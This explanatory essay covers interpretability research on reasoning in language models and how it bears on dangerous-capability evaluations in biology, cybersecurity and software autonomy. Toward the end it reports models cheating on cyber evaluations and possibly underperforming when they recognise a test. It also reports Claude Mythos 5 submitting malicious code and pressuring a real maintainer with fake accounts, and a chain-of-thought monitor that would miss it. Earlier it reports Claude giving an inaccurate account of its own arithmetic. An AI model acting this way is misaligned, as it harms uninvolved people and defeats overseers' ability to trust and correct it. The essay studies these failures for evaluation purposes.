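The reasoning questions included school mathematics, and the memory questions included factual trivia. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, mixes the two kinds, so GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each of its questions needed. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the direction r separated the two groups across subjects and languages. Questions that GPT-4o rated higher tended to produce activations further along r, with a correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B.

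Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the activations while the model answered. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's score on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 29.2% to 44.7%, but its GSM8K score rose by only 1.6 points. Pushing the other way usually helped on memory questions. These results show that the direction affects what the model does, which a probe alone can't establish. But the researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question and tuned the strength on similar questions, so the model had some help in deciding how to approach each one.

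They also tried to detect memorisation. Suppressing the direction lowered scores more on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers, than on GSM8K. They suggest that the models had memorised some of GSM8K and so needed less reasoning to answer it. However, Długosz and colleagues found that the altered questions also contain larger numbers, and any disturbance to the model might lower scores more on harder arithmetic.

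*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested the claim on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, matching a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the activations. But a classifier using only the word counts of each question got 96.0% right, so the direction may mostly separate questions that sound like mathematics from questions that sound like trivia. A control with random labels scored at chance, as expected, but it could not have revealed this problem because the vocabulary really does differ between the two groups.

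Nabi then compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning. A direction fitted to the new version still classified 99.5% of the questions correctly, but its cosine similarity with the old direction averaged only 0.45 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. The two are still related, since random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero. This result comes from one small model, but it means an evaluator shouldn't assume that a direction found before a round of training keeps its meaning afterwards.

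### How models add

Arithmetic suits this kind of research because people know exactly which methods would work. One small network learned clock-style addition, in which numbers wrap around a dial, so 5 + 7 is 2 on a dial with ten positions. The network converted the numbers into rotations. It turned five tenths of the way around a circle, then another seven tenths, and read off where it stopped. Few people would add this way, but the method works for any two numbers on such a dial.

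Larger models are harder to analyze. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement that approximates part of the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the components they replace. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another as the model produced a particular answer. Because the graph describes the replacement, they checked it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

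In this study's Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using a learned association on this question.

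To add 36 and 59, Claude also used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not what the model had done. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

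Claude used the feature for 6 and 9 far from ordinary sums, even though it looks like an entry in a memorised table. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In both cases, nobody had asked the model to add, and it had to work out from the context what to add.

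Circuit tracing can also expose imitation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, describes a case in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should produce, then found steps that led to it. Such a solution may read like any other even though its steps did not produce the answer.

### How far the methods reach

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even these examples explain only a small part of what the model was doing. They can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often a model uses it.

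*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team shifted its focus over the previous year. The team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't mention in their text. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The chain of thought is therefore becoming less informative, while the tools for looking inside models remain incomplete.

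A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar shift at Google DeepMind, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. The belief that networks do pack concepts together was the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, so if he is right, the failure of the "reasoning features" may partly reflect a poor choice of tool.

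Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new tool that translates a model's activations into words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. They ask readers to treat this as a preliminary result.

### Would a collection of heuristics count against reasoning?

When researchers do find a mechanism, it is often a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than a single algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku short descriptions of patients and asked which other symptom a doctor should check. For a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, features for the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about her vision. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features,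 it suggested asking about her appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder problem. This resembles a doctor's reasoning, but across their medical examples the researchers found many heuristics working in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

A system made of such parts could still be reasoning, if reasoning means having a procedure that still works without familiar cues. School addition also depends on a memorised table, with 100 sums of single digits, but it works for numbers of any length because a rule for carrying combines the entries correctly. Whether the system reasons in this sense depends on how widely its combination of parts works.

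We can use Claude's two paths for addition, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit, to choose a test. If the last digit is 5, the possible answers are 10 apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. For example, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. This works for any two-digit numbers as long as the estimate is that close. For ten-digit numbers, an estimate that close would be nearly as hard as the sum itself, so the model would need some other way to get the middle digits. Long sums are therefore a useful test of whether the model can do more than combine these two paths.

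A small model's failure shows why ordinary tests can miss such limits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) recounts how the researchers Quirke and Barez took apart a one-layer model that added five-digit numbers. It failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where the carry from the last digits has to pass through all four of the others. With random digits, the last pair produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other pairs adds up to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. The chance of such a sum is

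0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A test with 1,000 random sums would have only about a 4% chance of including one, so the model could easily get a perfect score without having a general method for carrying. An evaluator who knew how it handled carries could write such a sum on purpose.

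## What does this mean for evaluations of dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause severe harm, or seriously help someone else cause it, for example by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, so a misleading score can do more damage in these evaluations than in a ranking of models.

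### What the results decide

Several developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to capabilities. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing the model. Anthropic has a similar policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. Governments also test models, and Britain's does so through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

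An evaluation raises a false alarm if it indicates a dangerous ability that the model lacks. The model may have recalled the answers to a published test, or written text that only sounds expert, as the ChatGPT imitators did when crowd workers rated their answers highly. An evaluation gives false reassurance if the model has the ability but the test doesn't reveal it, perhaps because an odd format hurt the model's performance or the evaluator didn't give it the right tools.

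A false alarm delays a useful model or burdens it with safeguards it doesn't need. These can make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions, as METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, points out. False reassurance can put a dangerous model within reach of people who would misuse it. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing it without safeguards if it is, and A the cost of adding safeguards if it isn't. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding when

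pM > (1 − p)A, or p > A / (A + M).

If a miss would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 50 is invented, and real safeguards only partly work. But the calculation shows why doubts about a high score may not justify dropping the safeguards. Learning that a test was contaminated might lower p from 40% to 15%, still far above 2%.

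### Dangerous knowledge and remembered answers

Contamination checks and altered tests help show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it. A risk decision should also consider what the model recalled. Recalling that the answer to question 12 is C doesn't help anyone outside the test, but a model that recalls a published attack and explains it to someone who couldn't have found or followed it alone may do as much harm as one that worked out the attack itself.

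Reasoning still matters, because a memorised method may fail when the target's software differs from the published case. But evaluators can test for this failure directly by giving the model realistic tasks it hasn't seen. If the model does well enough on those tasks to cause harm, they don't need to determine whether it reasoned.

In the earlier example, a model scores 80% on a public test but only 50% on equally hard fresh questions. If the developer's threshold for concern is 40%, the model exceeds it on the fresh questions alone, so the concern stands even though the public score came largely from memory. With 100 fresh questions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the result would be much less clear if the threshold were 45%.

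Choosing the threshold is harder, because nobody knows what score on a set of questions corresponds to real help with a weapon. Biology evaluators have tried to find out by making their tests more like the real task.

### Biology: questions and written plans

The easiest biology tests to repeat on every new model are sets of questions with fixed answers, often multiple-choice. According to METR, AI companies could use these tests to help rule out danger as long as the models did worse than experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most such tests can no longer rule out danger, and a high score doesn't show whether the model could help anyone in a laboratory.

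One reason for doubt is that experts write the questions in technical language, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out. An expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, but a novice may not know what to ask in the first place.

Other studies measure uplift, the improvement a model brings, by comparing the marks given to plans that people write with and without a model's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A 2024 comparison of teams with and without a model found no significant uplift. A later trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 means no uplift.

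A ratio of average scores depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If they average 50%, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2. The scores may also be a poor guide to whether a plan would work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial with a marking scheme of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. A plan with 13 of them would score 93% if each counted equally, yet the missing one might make it useless. A model could therefore double the average score without producing a workable plan. It could also supply the one element a plan needs to work and barely change the score. Expert-sounding text may also sway markers, though a checklist makes this less likely.

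Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with the existing model Kimi K3 to find out how much risk releasing Beam would add. This is a sensible question for a release decision, but a small difference could also mean that both models are dangerous. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection used the trial as only one input to its assessment, which seems right, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

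Models help novices a great deal with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of such tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

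### Biology: trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) counts uplift as real only when AI enables a novice to carry out a complex task competently. In its pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group with a model tended to do better, but ten participants are too few to show whether the model was the reason.

The largest trial so far ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

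The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

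*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The table compares their forecasts with the actual percentages of participants who completed the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
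|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group finished. That was a surprise, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. But so few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about how much the models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models more than doubling the completion rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

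The models look more helpful when judged by partial progress. More people in the model group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% compared with 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more tentative than the main result.

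Models that beat virologists on test questions may have helped so little partly because they sometimes gave bad advice, especially on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. The participants may also have failed to get the models' best answers. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. Zhang and colleagues' study also suggests that novices don't get the best out of models, since the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Using the models more doesn't seem to solve this, as the heavier users in Hong and colleagues' trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

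The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score doesn't translate directly into help for a novice, but much weaker evidence that models are safe. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Laboratory automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models working as agents on three tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. Every agent outperformed the median expert on every task. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. This is one step of a long process, but a robot rather than a novice carried out the model's instructions.

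The models in the Active Site trial are also obsolete. Four new leading models were released during the trial, and METR notes that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and continuing to use benchmarks for each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, so METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

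This plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. It can't do that for copies that other people have already downloaded. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to build.

### Cybersecurity

Cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Competitors publish solutions to many public challenges, so a model may score well by recalling them. A private range, which simulates a whole computer network, is harder to solve from memory because the model has to link many steps and no complete solution is available to learn from.

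UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports results on both kinds of test. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

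Ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even an unreliable model can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

An attacker can also tell when an attempt has worked, much as a proof-checker can recognise a correct proof among many wrong ones. Repeated attempts are less worrying if failures alert the defenders, who may then block the rest. An evaluation should therefore record both how often the model succeeded and how noticeable its failures were.

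A newly found flaw in real software is the clearest evidence of ability beyond recall, because there was no published description of it to remember. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws. TNW reported that security researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models. Such discoveries show that models can help find serious flaws, but, like a few famous proofs, they don't show how often models succeed. Tests on a private range can measure that, but the range may be easier to attack than a well-defended network, so evaluators need both kinds of evidence.

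Models can also get the flag in a way the evaluator didn't intend. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. How cheating should affect the risk judgement depends on the method. A model that looks up a published solution has shown little of the skill under test. A model that breaks out of the test environment to find the answer may have shown a more dangerous skill than the one the evaluator meant to measure. Counting both attempts as passes would overstate the first model's ability, and discarding both would understate the second's.

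### Software autonomy

Evaluators also want to know how much a model can do without supervision. Coding tests provide part of the evidence, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks progress in autonomous software engineering, so the faults in the SWE-bench tests affect risk decisions too. When OpenAI first audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score had risen only 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The audit found that many of the tasks that models still failed were faulty. Without that finding, someone assessing risk could reasonably have concluded that coding ability was levelling off.

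Suppose a model solves a share a of the sound tasks in a benchmark and passes a share b of the broken ones. If 30% are broken, as OpenAI estimates for SWE-bench Pro, its score is

S = 0.7a + 0.3b.

A model could score 60% by solving 86% of the sound tasks and passing none of the broken ones. It could also score 60% by solving 43% of the sound tasks and passing all the broken ones, because it remembers the solutions or the tests accept incomplete work. If the developer would start to worry at 70% of sound tasks, the score doesn't show whether the model has reached that threshold.

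Removing the broken tasks helps, but the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro found different numbers of them, and OpenAI considers the labels from the review led by AI agents conservative. For future tests, OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks instead of taking them from public projects. It points to GDPval, in which professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole result. This makes it less likely that models have already seen the tasks, and it lets reviewers accept solutions that an automatic test would wrongly reject. However, it costs more and brings back the risk that graders will reward style.

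Even a valid coding test measures only part of autonomy. It gives the model a defined problem, but a model working unsupervised for days would also have to decide what to do next and notice when its plan had failed.

### How hard did the evaluator try?

Capability evaluators should put as much effort and time into elicitation as a determined user could. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the set-up. If two set-ups produced a similar gap in a cyber evaluation, and the danger threshold lay between the two scores, the choice of set-up would determine whether the model was judged to exceed it. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so users can become able to do more with the same model after the evaluation.

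A model may also score low because it refuses to answer, which may show that its safeguards work but not that it lacks the knowledge. UK AISI and Active Site therefore ran tests with some safeguards off. A company should test the safeguards separately, and give them less weight if users will be able to download the model and remove them. A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, even when the evaluator has tried hard.

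Help from an expert can inflate a result, as in the Clever Hans effect. But a test that informs a risk decision should still include as much human help as the people in the threat scenario could provide. Its participants should therefore have the same level of skill as those people, whether they are novices or trained teams.

Some problems may appear only during long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, after a 24-hour review, the most concerning behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview emerged when Anthropic's own staff used it. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to test in that time. The institute still considers tests before release necessary, but would put more weight on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

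### Is the model acting out a story?

Some evaluations test what a model will choose to do. For example, evaluators might tell a model that its owners plan to shut it down, then give it a way to stop them. Fiction contains many stories like this, so the model may respond as a fictional AI would, in which case the test might show only that it can imitate a villain.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised this kind of research more broadly by comparing studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes, too readily attributed human traits to the animals and lacked a strong theory, and that studies of scheming risked the same mistakes. To find out whether a model is acting out a story, an evaluator needs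 to compare how it behaves in the same situation with and without reason to think the situation is real.

An accident at UK AISI led to such a comparison. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

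Features of the test probably contributed. Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Mythos 5 had also referred to the people it targeted as "personas". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were at first unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

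*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident offline, with another program imitating the responses of real systems. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of a model's work to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

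With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

The questions work like the comprehension checks in counterfactual tests. Mythos 5 could use the new information to answer them correctly, but it didn't act differently. If it had attacked only because it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, the new information should have made the attacks less frequent. The direct prohibition did make a large difference, so the model could respond to the summary. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, at least for this incident.

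The actual cause of the behaviour is less clear. The replay was a simulation, and Mythos 5 may have suspected this while it worked, even if it answered differently when asked. A direct question also draws attention to the possibility of harm. Across the models that attacked, only 11–57% of the attack runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have considered such harm.

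Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

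That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so we would expect bad arguments to be more common for the view that the maintainer was simulated. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

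Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior when they ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but the reasons it gave for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, so it may try where an attack is easier.

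The models' beliefs about the test could have raised or lowered these rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have attacked less if it had thought they were real. Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models didn't recognise the test.

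A model that is acting out a story may still hurt people. Before the UK incident, Anthropic had found four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude had good reason to think the targets were fictional, but this did not protect them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

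A monitor that reads the chain of thought can also miss a mistaken belief of this kind. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.
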